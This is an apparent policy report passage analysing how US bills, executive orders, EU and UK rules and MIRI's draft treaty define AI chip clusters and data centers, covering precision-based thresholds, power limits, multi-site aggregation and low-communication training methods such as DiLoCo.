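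A drafter could fix this by writing "at 16-bit precision, without sparsity" after the number, or by using TPP, the export-control measure that multiplies speed by bit length. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 at both 16 and 8 bits. A B300 has a TPP of 36,000 at 16 and 8 bits and about 56,000 at 4 bits, so its 4-bit figure is about 1.6 times its 16-bit figure, compared with six times when only speed is counted. Fixing the precision at 16 bits is simpler, but it would understate the performance of chips that are unusually fast at low precision.

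### A treaty limit of 16 chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence, has proposed a far lower limit. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of AI chips or a networked cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and have a combined speed of about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s at 16 bits, or about 1/6,300 of 10^20 FLOP/s.

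The draft defines an H100-equivalent as 989 teraflops at 16 bits or a TPP of 15,824, without sparsity, so it largely avoids the problem of precision. A covered cluster must exceed 16 H100-equivalents, so three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are covered, but two are not. A single eight-chip B300 server is also over the limit.

The treaty also requires only one of its three conditions to be met, whereas the executive order required machines to share both a data center and a fast network. Under the treaty, chips form a networked cluster if they are physically co-located, if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if they are networked to perform workloads together. This makes the definition hard to escape by moving machines apart or slowing the network. But if two unrelated companies each keep ten H100s in the same building, those chips could count as one covered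 cluster even if no cable joins them.

The phrase "any set of AI chips" is even broader. Its literal meaning would cover 17 H100s in 17 countries, since the draft mentions location and networking only when it explains what a networked cluster is. MIRI clearly doesn't intend this, because the treaty allows small, separate groups of chips to stay outside monitored facilities. A final text would need to specify which chips belong to the same set.

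MIRI says the limit should be high enough that ordinary people don't break it by accident, and few individuals own more than 16 H100s or have a 25 Gbit/s connection outside a data center. It should also be low enough to prevent dangerous work and to make it difficult to combine many small, unmonitored clusters. Under the draft, training runs above 10^22 operations need approval, and 16 H100s running at full speed would take about a week to reach that amount. MIRI calls its numbers best guesses that need further study.

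The treaty's limit of 16 H100s allows for thousands of such clusters working together and for better algorithms making smaller training runs more dangerous. A single cluster running at 40 percent utilization would need about a century to repeat the GPT-4 training computation, so whether 16 is the right number depends on how likely these two developments are. MIRI assumes the worst about both because it thinks a single failure could be fatal to humanity.

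The draft has much more detailed rules for covered clusters than the US texts do. Governments would have 120 days to move all covered clusters to declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor them. They would also keep a register of the type, number, location and interconnects of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update it at least every 90 days. The draft would also prohibit owners from splitting a cluster to get below the limit or rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring. None of the three US cluster definitions has a rule against splitting.

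MIRI added the memory limit in 2026. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that under the earlier definition, which counted only speed, someone could hide thousands of chips in small groups, each below the limit, and train a model across them over the internet. The treaty already banned this, but an inspector who found one group could not have proved a violation, since its owner could deny any connection to the others.

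Memory matters for training across several sites because internet connections are too slow for chips to exchange results constantly, so each site must hold the model, or a large piece of it, and work longer between exchanges. The new limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so it now takes ten H200s to exceed the limit, rather than 17.

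MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and multiplies the number of sites needed by five. These figures could be far off because they come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger, untested scales. It is more certain that the change makes secret training harder, because a group that can hold fewer chips can do less computation.

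A low limit is also harder to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and concluded that finding hidden facilities becomes intractable as the limit falls. Satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A cluster at the executive order's limit would have about 100,000 H100s, if its computing speed is measured at 16-bit precision. A cluster at MIRI's limit would fit in two servers, which almost any office building could house.

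Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, tips and tracking of chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips would work even with a low limit, because only a few companies make the essential parts. Chips already in use are harder to track. They cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies. Of the rest, hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. MIRI's definition could therefore work for new chips long before it worked for old ones.

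### Other definitions from 2026

Senator Mark Warner's tax bill, now before Congress, defines an "AI data center." The bill would let owners of qualifying AI data centers deduct the cost of their equipment faster and would require large centers to publish their use of energy, water and backup power. According to PolicyRisk's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), an AI data center must be dedicated to information technology, contain at least one graphics processing unit (GPU), and use at least 20 percent of its capacity to develop or operate AI.

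This would be a poor definition for a rule about frontier AI. It has no minimum speed or network bandwidth, so a small server room could qualify. It could also miss very large sites, because the US Senate text (2026) defines a GPU as a circuit designed to accelerate "image rendering, graphics processing, and parallel computation tasks." Google did not design its TPUs for graphics, so a hall with a hundred thousand of them and no GPUs might not count as an AI data center. The definition makes more sense for taxes, since an owner who wants the deduction has a reason to show that the site does AI work, while an owner facing a license requirement would have the opposite incentive.

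A draft US export rule from early 2026 took the simplest approach, counting chips of a named model. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes licensing tiers based on planned computing capacity. The lowest tier covers up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, only about 2 percent of 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Counting a named chip avoids arguments over numerical precision, but the rule then needs a way to convert other chips into equivalents, and the threshold becomes less meaningful as newer models arrive.

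The draft disappeared from the government's regulatory tracker in March. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration (Freifeld, 2026), so it provides little evidence about whether the tiers would have worked.

### Laws that regulate models and developers

The main AI safety laws that governments have passed since the executive order don't define a facility. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its provider must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

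California's SB 53 of September 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to assess catastrophic risks, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators raised the revenue threshold for these developers from $100 million to $500 million after opposition to the bill. SB 53 kept SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster but dropped its duties for companies that operate clusters. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also regulates frontier model developers.

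This approach avoids most of the boundary problems. A training run of 10^26 operations counts the same whether it uses one building or six, and whether the developer rents or owns the machines. The developer counts the operations it actually performed, so sparse speeds on a data sheet don't matter, although an 8-bit operation may still count the same as a 16-bit one. The duty also falls on the company that knows what the model can do, and a weather service with a large cluster doesn't have to file anything.

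Thresholds for models also have gaps. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites earlier research on four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model it already has, or use much more computing power during inference, when the model answers questions. The paper also points out that the EU law and the executive order's model threshold attach no duties to the computing power used for inference.

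The executive order's cluster definition would have covered some of these cases, because it depended on what the machines could do. A company that used 150,000 H100s in one data center only to run existing models would still have had to report them if their network was fast enough.

Without reports on facilities, a regulator also depends on developers to report their own models. A cluster at the executive order's limit, running at 40 percent utilization, would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. If an official knew that such a cluster had been running for a year but had received no report of a large model, the official could ask the owner how the cluster had been used. Under a law that covers only developers, the official might not know the cluster existed.

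## Can electrical power stand in for computing capacity?

Several laws and bills identify large data centers by the electricity they can use rather than the speed of their chips. Utilities meter power, and a developer has to arrange it long before the chips arrive, so a regulator can check it more easily than computing capacity. But data centers with the same power capacity can run very different amounts of AI computing, and some run none.

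### The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, would ban building or upgrading AI data centers in the United States until Congress passed laws that met certain conditions, such as federal approval of AI products before release and protection against higher electricity bills. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

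Under the bill, buildings and equipment on one site or on connected sites, with a common owner or operator, are an AI data center if they meet either of two tests:

- Use: they "are used for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale."
- Power: they have a maximum rated capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts, and they can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool their hardware with liquid. The liquid must flow to individual components or surround the hardware.

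The definition is much broader than a 20-megawatt limit because a site has to meet only one of these tests. A 2-megawatt building that runs a popular chatbot could count under the use test, which sets no minimum power. A bank's 25-megawatt data center with one dense rack could count under the power test, even if it does no AI work. Requiring sites to meet both tests would exempt the bank's data center, but it would also exempt any AI cluster below 20 megawatts.

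The bill doesn't define "at scale," so nobody can tell how small an AI site would have to be to fail the use test. *Section by Section*, a summary of the bill, doesn't define the phrase either. It also replaces the 20-kilowatt figure with "high-performance server racks," which suggests more specialized equipment than the bill requires.

The use test is hard to apply to new construction, because a building that hasn't been built isn't yet "used for" anything. Rated power, rack supply and cooling appear in the engineering plans, so the power test would probably decide most cases for new sites. The use test would matter more when the owner of a smaller AI site wanted to upgrade it.

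The same definition determines which sites appear in quarterly public reports from the Department of Energy. The bill lists eleven subjects for these reports, including water, noise, emissions and wages, but not the number of chips or the computing capacity. Another section would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers in countries without comparable laws.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4214 on March 25, 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on June 24, and it has the same definition (U.S. House of Representatives, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes the aim as a temporary halt until Congress deals with AI's economic, environmental and safety effects.

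Neither bill had left committee by the end of August, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). An Associated Press report published by PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), described the proposal as unlikely to advance in either chamber. However, *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to the bill, reports that Democrats have since won both chambers in November, that the House version had 20 co-sponsors, and that Sanders had called for a moratorium again. Both bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

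### Other power limits and their purposes

The Act's wording on sites and owners closely matches that of a New York environmental bill from seven weeks earlier, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law* (2026), S.9144. The New York bill also uses the 20-megawatt figure, but it covers sites that mainly process, store or transmit data or host websites, whether or not they do AI work. Its findings are about electricity prices, water, farmland, electronic waste and the climate, and it would block new permits for more than three years. The federal bill seems to have taken the New York definition, or a model common to both bills, and added signs of AI use.

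New York's legislature passed a different bill in June. It would pause permits for one year for sites with a peak load over 20 megawatts, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). In July, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered her own one-year pause on state environmental permits. Her order applies above 50 megawatts and exempts hospitals, research centers and education facilities, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). As of late November, she had not signed or vetoed the legislature's bill, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026), and she has until the end of the year to decide. A 30-megawatt project can therefore still get its permits, but the bill would pause them for a year if she signs it.

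President Trump's executive order of July 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) aims instead to speed up the construction of AI data centers by easing regulation and offering federal land. It defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load "dedicated to AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation."

The words "new" and "dedicated" narrow this definition. An existing 300-megawatt site could replace all its chips without qualifying, because it would add no load. A new 150-megawatt building that set aside 80 megawatts for AI wouldn't qualify either. These gaps matter little in an order about permits, but a rule about AI capacity that used the same definition would miss both sites. The 100-megawatt threshold would also exclude most sites in some places. Electricity costs and state rules on gas-powered generators keep the vast majority of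 California's data centers below that size, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills to regulate data center industry, criticizes Trump for inaction* (2026).

The European Union's threshold is 200 times lower. A European Commission regulation requires data centers to report to a European database if their computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. The explanatory memorandum in the Commission's *First phase of the establishment of a common Union rating scheme* (2024) ties the rule to energy efficiency and to the EU's target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 percent by 2030.

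The United Kingdom's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, covers data centers with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or at least 10 megawatts if the site serves only its owner. Their operators would have to manage security risks and report serious incidents. The bill aims to protect services that the country relies on, so a small site that holds hospital records may matter more than a large AI cluster.

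### Whose megawatts count

The European and British limits apply to the computing equipment alone, while the Moratorium Act's limit applies to the whole site, including cooling and lighting. Engineers compare the two using power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy use of the whole site divided by that of its computing equipment. The European Commission's draft *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (March 2026) would give a data center an A for a PUE of 1.15 or less and a B for a PUE above that, up to 1.25.

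If two sites each have 17 megawatts of identical computing equipment, but one has a PUE of 1.15 and the other 1.25, the first uses 19.6 megawatts in total and falls below the Act's limit, while the second uses 21.3 megawatts and exceeds it. Treating the more wasteful site more strictly may be reasonable in an environmental rule, but there is no reason to do so in a compute rule, since both sites can do the same calculations.

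"Maximum rated power capacity" is also ambiguous. Many data centers have two independent power supplies so that they can keep running if one fails. A site with two 12-megawatt supplies has 24 megawatts of supply equipment, but it can use only 12 if it needs to keep the other 12 in reserve. The Act doesn't specify which figure to use. A rule for AI should measure the power available to computing equipment at one time, excluding the spare supply.

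### From megawatts to chips

Converting a site's power into a number of chips requires a figure for power per chip that includes the chip's share of the server, network and cooling. Pilz and colleagues estimate that Colossus needed about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips in March 2025, or 1.5 kilowatts each. Servers with H100s account for about 1.25 kilowatts of that, and the rest is overhead, equal to 20 percent of the server power.

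For a site built in 2025 or 2026, van Berkel's figure of 120 kilowatts per rack of 72 B300s works out to 1.67 kilowatts per chip. With the same overhead, the total is 2 kilowatts per chip.

The table assumes that a site is exactly at the limit and uses all its power for AI chips. The speeds are theoretical peaks at 16 bits, without sparsity. For the EU and UK limits, the calculation leaves out the 20 percent overhead.

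| Rule | Limit | H100s | FLOP/s | B300s | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting | 0.5 MW, equipment | 400 | 4.0 × 10^17 | 300 | 6.8 × 10^17 |
| UK bill, most sites | 1 MW, equipment | 800 | 7.9 × 10^17 | 600 | 1.4 × 10^18 |
| UK bill, owner's use only | 10 MW, equipment | 8,000 | 7.9 × 10^18 | 6,000 | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| Moratorium Act and New York bills | 20 MW, site | 13,300 | 1.3 × 10^19 | 10,000 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
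| New York governor's order | 50 MW, site | 33,300 | 3.3 × 10^19 | 25,000 | 5.6 × 10^19 |
| US permitting order | 100 MW, new load | 66,700 | 6.6 × 10^19 | 50,000 | 1.1 × 10^20 |

At 40 percent utilization, the 20-megawatt B300 site could repeat the GPT-4 training computation in about 26 days. A B300 site at the EU's limit would need more than two years.

The same 20 megawatts could run about 20,000 A100s, at roughly 1 kilowatt each, for a total of 6.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Switching to H100s multiplies that capacity by 2.1, and switching from H100s to B300s multiplies it by another 1.7. An owner can therefore stay just below a fixed power limit and have 3.6 times as much AI capacity as two chip generations earlier. The gain is larger if developers also use lower precision. Going from H100s at 8 bits to B300s at 4 bits raises the site's speed more than fivefold, to 1.4 × 10^20 operations per second.

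A power limit quickly stops matching a computing limit as chips become more efficient. Reaching the 10^20 FLOP/s threshold in the 2023 executive order takes about 320 megawatts of A100s, 150 megawatts of H100s or 89 megawatts of B300s. A 100-megawatt limit would therefore cover every H100 cluster that reaches the threshold, but miss B300 clusters that reach it using less than 100 megawatts.

Equipment power per H100-equivalent varies even between sites from the same period. Epoch AI's estimates work out to 1.27 kilowatts at New Carlisle and 0.85 at Colossus 2. The B300 figures in the table imply 0.73, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

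Owners can also add capacity without using more power. If a 20-megawatt site replaces its H100s with B300s, its speed rises by 70 percent. A rule that depends on new load won't apply to this change, and the owner may not need a new permit. The Moratorium Act would stop the replacement if it counts as "upgrading," which the bill doesn't define.

### What regulators and outsiders can check

Despite these problems, power has practical advantages. A utility's meter gives the regulator a record that the operator doesn't control, and it shows how much electricity the site actually uses, not only how much it could use. A grid connection also takes longer to arrange than a delivery of chips, so a developer may apply for 200 megawatts before choosing which chips to buy. At that point, the developer could only guess at the site's FLOP/s.

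Electrical power is useful for finding places where a large AI cluster could appear. A cryptocurrency mine currently has no AI capacity, but its owner could replace the mining machines with AI chips and keep the substation. An inspector may therefore want such a site on a watch list.

A utility's records understate a data center's power use when the company runs its own gas turbines, because that electricity doesn't pass through the utility's meter. But turbines are hard to hide. In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published aerial photographs of 35 turbines at the Colossus data center and thermal images showing that 33 were giving off heat.

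Outsiders can also estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so a site needs enough cooling equipment to remove the heat produced at peak load. An analyst can count the cooling units on a satellite image, identify their type and multiply the count by the heat each unit can remove. The result is closer to a maximum than to actual use, because operators install spare units and a half-empty hall can have a full set of coolers.

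Satellites can find data centers as small as about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, which is half the Moratorium Act's threshold. Outsiders could therefore check whether most sites above 20 megawatts had registered, while enforcing a 500-kilowatt limit depends on honest reports or inspections. But a site that satellites estimate at 20 megawatts could hold anything from no AI chips to 10,000 B300s.

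### Do dense racks and liquid cooling identify AI?

S.9144's definition relies on power and general computing, so it covers cloud storage, web hosting and probably cryptocurrency mining, since mining is a form of data processing. The Moratorium Act adds criteria for rack density and liquid cooling, which are meant to exclude ordinary sites.

Power per rack distinguishes typical business servers from the latest AI hardware. Ordinary racks usually draw less than 10 kilowatts, while a rack of 72 B300s draws 120. An outsider can estimate the difference by dividing a building's power by its floor area, because a hall of 120-kilowatt racks uses 15 times as much power per square foot as an equally crowded hall of 8-kilowatt racks.

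The Act's limit of 20 kilowatts is much closer to what ordinary equipment draws. A modern server without AI chips can draw 0.9 kilowatts, so a rack of 24 exceeds the limit. A site also needs to be able to deliver that much power to only "a single server rack," so one dense rack would be enough to classify a 60-megawatt web hosting site as an AI data center.

AI sites can also stay below the limit. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so an owner could fill a site of any size with one server per rack without any rack reaching 20 kilowatts. The same arrangement would work with Nvidia's eight-chip B300 server, which draws about 14 kilowatts and works with air cooling. But the owner would need many more racks than with Nvidia's 72-chip system, and would lose the very fast links that join all 72 chips. Those links matter a great deal for some work, so an owner would have to give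 up more to avoid the definition with B300s than with H100s.

Liquid cooling has similar exceptions. Amazon designed its Trainium2 chips for air cooling and installed them in large numbers at New Carlisle. New Carlisle, the largest AI site by power, could therefore fail the cooling test and meet the definition only because of its dense racks or its use. A bitcoin mine, meanwhile, could pass the cooling test. The bitcoin miner Riot announced in 2021 that it would submerge 200 megawatts of mining machines in liquid at its site in Texas, and such machines can do almost nothing except the one calculation that bitcoin requires.

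Scientific supercomputers could train AI models but mostly do other work, which is the same problem the weather service's H100s raised under the export rules. El Capitan, which the US government built mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, draws about 30 megawatts and uses liquid cooling. It meets the Act's power test, and the bill has no exemption for government or research sites.

The table applies the definitions to six hypothetical sites. Air-cooled racks at the first and fourth sites can receive no more than 15 kilowatts.

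| Site | 16-bit FLOP/s | S.9144 | Act's power test | Act's use test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 MW web hosting, air cooling | Little | Yes | No | No |
| 60 MW web hosting, one 20 kW rack | Little | Yes | Yes | No |
| 60 MW bitcoin mine, immersion cooling | None | Probably | Yes | No |
| 60 MW of H100s, one server per rack, air cooling | 4.0 × 10^19 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 15 MW of B300s, 72 per rack | 1.7 × 10^19 | No | No | Probably |
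| 60 MW of B300s, 72 per rack | 6.8 × 10^19 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The added markers correctly exclude the ordinary web hosting site, which S.9144 covers. But the power test still includes a bitcoin mine with no AI capacity, and it excludes both 40,000 H100s and the 15-megawatt B300 site, which has more AI capacity than a 20-megawatt site full of H100s.

A drafter could fix the problem of the single dense rack by requiring that dense racks together draw more than 20 megawatts. Raising the density limit from 20 to 60 kilowatts would exclude more ordinary servers, but it would also exclude racks that hold four H100 servers and draw about 40 kilowatts. Neither change would exclude the bitcoin mine if its tanks were dense enough.

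The Act relies on its use test to cover AI sites that the power test misses. To apply the use test, officials would need to know how much AI work counts as "at scale," and the obvious ways to specify that are a number of chips or an amount of computing capacity.

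## What counts as one data center when machines are spread over several buildings or sites?

An aggregation rule can treat a building, a campus, a network or everything that one company owns as one data center. The choice mattered less when developers trained each large model in one place, but some companies now train a single model across sites hundreds of miles apart.

### Five buildings under four boundaries

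Suppose a company owns five buildings on one campus, each with a theoretical peak of 3 × 10^19 operations per second. Reaching that peak at 16-bit precision would take about 13,300 B300s per building, drawing about 27 megawatts. The fiber between the buildings is fast enough for all five to train one model. If a law applies from 10^20 operations per second, each building is at 30 percent of the threshold, but together they reach 1.5 × 10^20, or 150 percent.

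Suppose the company had put two of the buildings 500 kilometers away. The three on the original campus would have 9 × 10^19 and the two at the distant site 6 × 10^19. The table shows which arrangements reach the limit under each boundary. In the table, "owner" means the owner of the chips.

| Boundary | Five on one campus | Two moved, fast link | Two moved, no fast link | Two moved and sold, fast link |
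|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | No | No | No | No |
| Campus | Yes | No | No | No |
| Network | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Owner | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Moving the two buildings changes the result only under the campus boundary, even though the machines can still train the same model. Losing the fast link then changes it only under the network boundary, and selling the two buildings changes it only under the owner boundary.

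An aggregation rule matters only if the limit is between the capacity of one building and that of the whole group. Each of these buildings far exceeds MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100s, so nobody would need to add them up. With a limit of 10^20, the aggregation rule determines whether the company has any duties.

### Buildings

The US export rules already have a definition based on the building. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "facilities" as a building or outdoor area in which people use something "built, installed, produced, or developed for a particular purpose." This covers a hall full of AI chips, but also almost any workplace.

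The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (January 2023) treat each building on a campus as a separate facility when one makes advanced chips and another makes older ones. If a building has both a restricted and an unrestricted production line, the control applies to the whole building. BIS also told suppliers to take extra care when several buildings share a campus and an address or belong to the same legal entity, so that goods meant for the unrestricted building don't end up in the restricted one.

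This answer works for chip factories because the control depends on what kind of chip a factory makes. A company can't turn an advanced production line into an older one by dividing it between two buildings. A computing limit depends on quantity, so if a company divides a cluster, each part can fall below the limit. BIS gave its answer only for chip factories. Copying it into a rule for AI data centers would exempt all five buildings in the example.

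Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the run used between 2 and 20 groups of 8,960 TPUs, probably in two to four buildings. Twenty groups would have a peak of about 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits, which exceeds a limit of 10^20. If the groups were divided equally, each building would be under that limit, at 82 percent of it with two buildings or 41 percent with four.

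A building has a clear address, and an inspector can usually see where it ends, but two halls joined by a corridor could be one building or two. The phrase "outdoor area" would help with chips in shipping containers on a concrete pad, but it doesn't settle whether the facility is one container, the pad or everything inside the fence.

### Campuses

Defining a data center as a campus would count Google's neighboring buildings together. It also suits inspections, because buildings on a campus often share a substation, a fence and a security desk. The drafter then has to specify where a campus ends. If the land must be contiguous, a public road or a strip of someone else's farmland could divide one campus into two.

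A maximum distance avoids that problem, but it makes it unclear how to group a chain of buildings. Suppose a rule adds together buildings less than 10 kilometers apart, as Epoch AI's rule of thumb does, and three buildings stand in a line, 8 kilometers apart. The middle building is close enough to both of the others, but those two are 16 kilometers from each other. If all three count as one data center, a longer chain could stretch across a county. If they don't, the middle building belongs to two data centers, and its capacity counts twice.

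The Bureau of Industry and Security's export rules also define a local area network as a system that lets data devices communicate directly and is confined to "a geographical area of moderate size," such as an office building, plant, campus or warehouse. The 2023 executive order left "data center networking" undefined. If a drafter used the local area network definition for that term, the five buildings on one campus would share a network, but the 500-kilometer link would not count.

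Whether it should count depends on how well distant machines can work together, which is mostly a question of bandwidth.

### Why training needs so much bandwidth

When developers train a model at several sites, they usually give each site a full copy of it. At each step, every site processes a different part of the training data and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers used to adjust each parameter. The sites then average their gradients, make the same change to every copy and begin the next step. A large run can take more than a million steps.

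During training, chips have to wait for the slowest one at every step. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud business, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that one bottleneck leaves the rest of the chips idle. Broken machines also leave the others idle. *Agora* (2026), a paper about training over the internet, cites Meta's largest Llama 3 run, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

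The amount of data per step depends on the size of the model. A model with one trillion parameters has one trillion numbers in its gradient, which at 16 bits each come to 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or 2 terabytes. In a common averaging method, the sites form a ring, and each link carries about that much in both directions at every step.

If a step takes five seconds and the company will accept a 5 percent delay, the exchange must finish in a quarter of a second, which requires 64 Tbit/s. A 100 Gbit/s link would need 160 seconds, so the chips would spend 97 percent of their time waiting. Companies can reduce the delay by exchanging some data while the chips are still calculating, but 100 Gbit/s would still be far too slow.

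Distance matters much less. A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer through fiber, so 500 kilometers adds only 2.5 milliseconds in each direction. Laying fiber underground over that distance would cost about $27 million at Epoch AI's rate of $53,000 per kilometer. That would add less than 1 percent to the cost of the five buildings and their chips, which would be roughly $4 billion at the prices Epoch AI uses for similar equipment.

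Epoch AI also analyzed a much larger case, in which 23 sites in the eastern United States draw 10 gigawatts in total and train a model with 72 trillion parameters. Each exchange between sites would move about 1.1 petabits (1.1 × 10^15 bits) and take 220 milliseconds over links of 6 petabits per second, which is 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. A 100-day run would take at most five days longer than at a single site. The 4,800-kilometer network would cost about $410 million, again less than 1 percent of the cost of the buildings.

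Nobody has built such a network, and Epoch AI notes that more links would mean more breakdowns, harder engineering and permits from many states. But its estimate makes it hard to defend a rule based on the assumption that a large training run must fit on one campus.

### Companies that link their own campuses

The 2025 governance paper *Distributed and Decentralised Training* distinguishes large cloud companies that train across their own clusters from communities that train models over the internet. The cloud companies are much closer to the frontier. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* says that Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses. In May 2025, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

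Microsoft has described its plans in the most detail. Its Fairwater data center in Atlanta began operating in October 2025 and connects directly to another Fairwater site in Wisconsin, about 700 miles away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that each site runs a single cluster, that the design allows for hundreds of thousands of chips, and that the network within each site provides 800 Gbit/s between chips. A dedicated fiber network, which Microsoft calls the AI WAN, joins the sites. A Microsoft manager described the result as "a network of sites supporting that one job."

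These are promotional announcements, and they don't name any model that Microsoft or its customers have trained across both sites. They give the length of the fiber, about 120,000 miles, but not the bandwidth between Wisconsin and Atlanta. They are good evidence of Microsoft's plans but weaker evidence of what it has done. Russinovich said that nobody had really run into the problem of training across regions yet, which is hard to reconcile with Google's experience unless he meant runs of the size Microsoft is planning.

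Companies have ordinary reasons to spread machines over several sites. Microsoft says it needed a second location because of the availability of land and power. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* likewise says that five gigawatts are hard to find in one place. According to Epoch AI, requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the US grid take over 55 months to process. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus when they can get enough power for it, because training is simpler there.

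If each campus counted as one data center, Wisconsin and Atlanta would be two data centers even while they trained the same model. At their planned size, this might not matter for a 10^20 limit, since 100,000 B300s at either site would exceed it. It would matter for a requirement based on combined capacity, such as a stricter security standard for the largest systems.

A boundary based on network connections can include too much. The AI WAN also connects Fairwater to Microsoft's older supercomputers, and the company describes the sites as part of its worldwide cloud. If any connection were enough, all of Azure, and even the whole internet, would count as one data center. The boundary therefore needs a minimum connection speed, which recent research has made much harder to choose.

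### Methods that synchronize less often

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a training method called DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication). Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging anything. It then sends the total change in its parameters, and the sites average these changes.

Suppose M sites all start with parameters θ, and site m has parameters θ_m after H training steps. The average change is Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θ_m). A second optimizer updates θ using Δ as the gradient, and every site receives the new θ before the next round. If H is 100, the sites exchange data once every 100 steps instead of after every step.

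Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the original experiments used up to 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. Developers can further reduce the data exchanged by sending each number at lower precision or sending only the largest changes. They can also send one part of the model at a time while training continues.

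For the model with one trillion parameters, 100 steps would take 500 seconds. At 4 bits per number, the sites would exchange 4 terabits in that time. If they send data continuously, this requires only 8 Gbit/s, while exchanging 16-bit gradients at every step would require 3.2 Tbit/s, 400 times as much. This calculation assumes that the methods work as well on a trillion parameters as on the far smaller models in published tests.

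Synchronizing less often also makes training less efficient, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If the trend continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single site to get the same result. For the five buildings, the factor would be about 1.4, so their 1.5 × 10^20 would be equivalent to around 1.1 × 10^20 at a single site, still just over the limit.

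A newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, does not require every site to finish at the same time. A central program collects updates from the sites that are ready, waits briefly for others and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. If one site fails, the others continue, and the failed site receives the current model when it comes back online.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports the largest published test across regions, in which Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model in four US regions. The links between regions ran at 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which existing internet connections between data centers can roughly provide, according to the paper. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization.

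*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) compared the method with conventional training on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, using eight groups of chips. Both methods produced models with similar scores on tests of text and images. This doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI's factor of 1.5, because a moderate difference in training computation may barely affect small models' test scores.

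The reliability results for Decoupled DiLoCo come from simulated breakdowns. With 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, a cluster using the method would do useful work 88 percent of the time. Google's announcement compares this with 27 percent for conventional training, but the paper also gives 58 percent for a conventional system that can continue without its broken machines. The 58 percent figure is a fairer comparison because Google already uses such a system. The researchers ran their actual experiments on thousands of chips.

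### How large these runs have been

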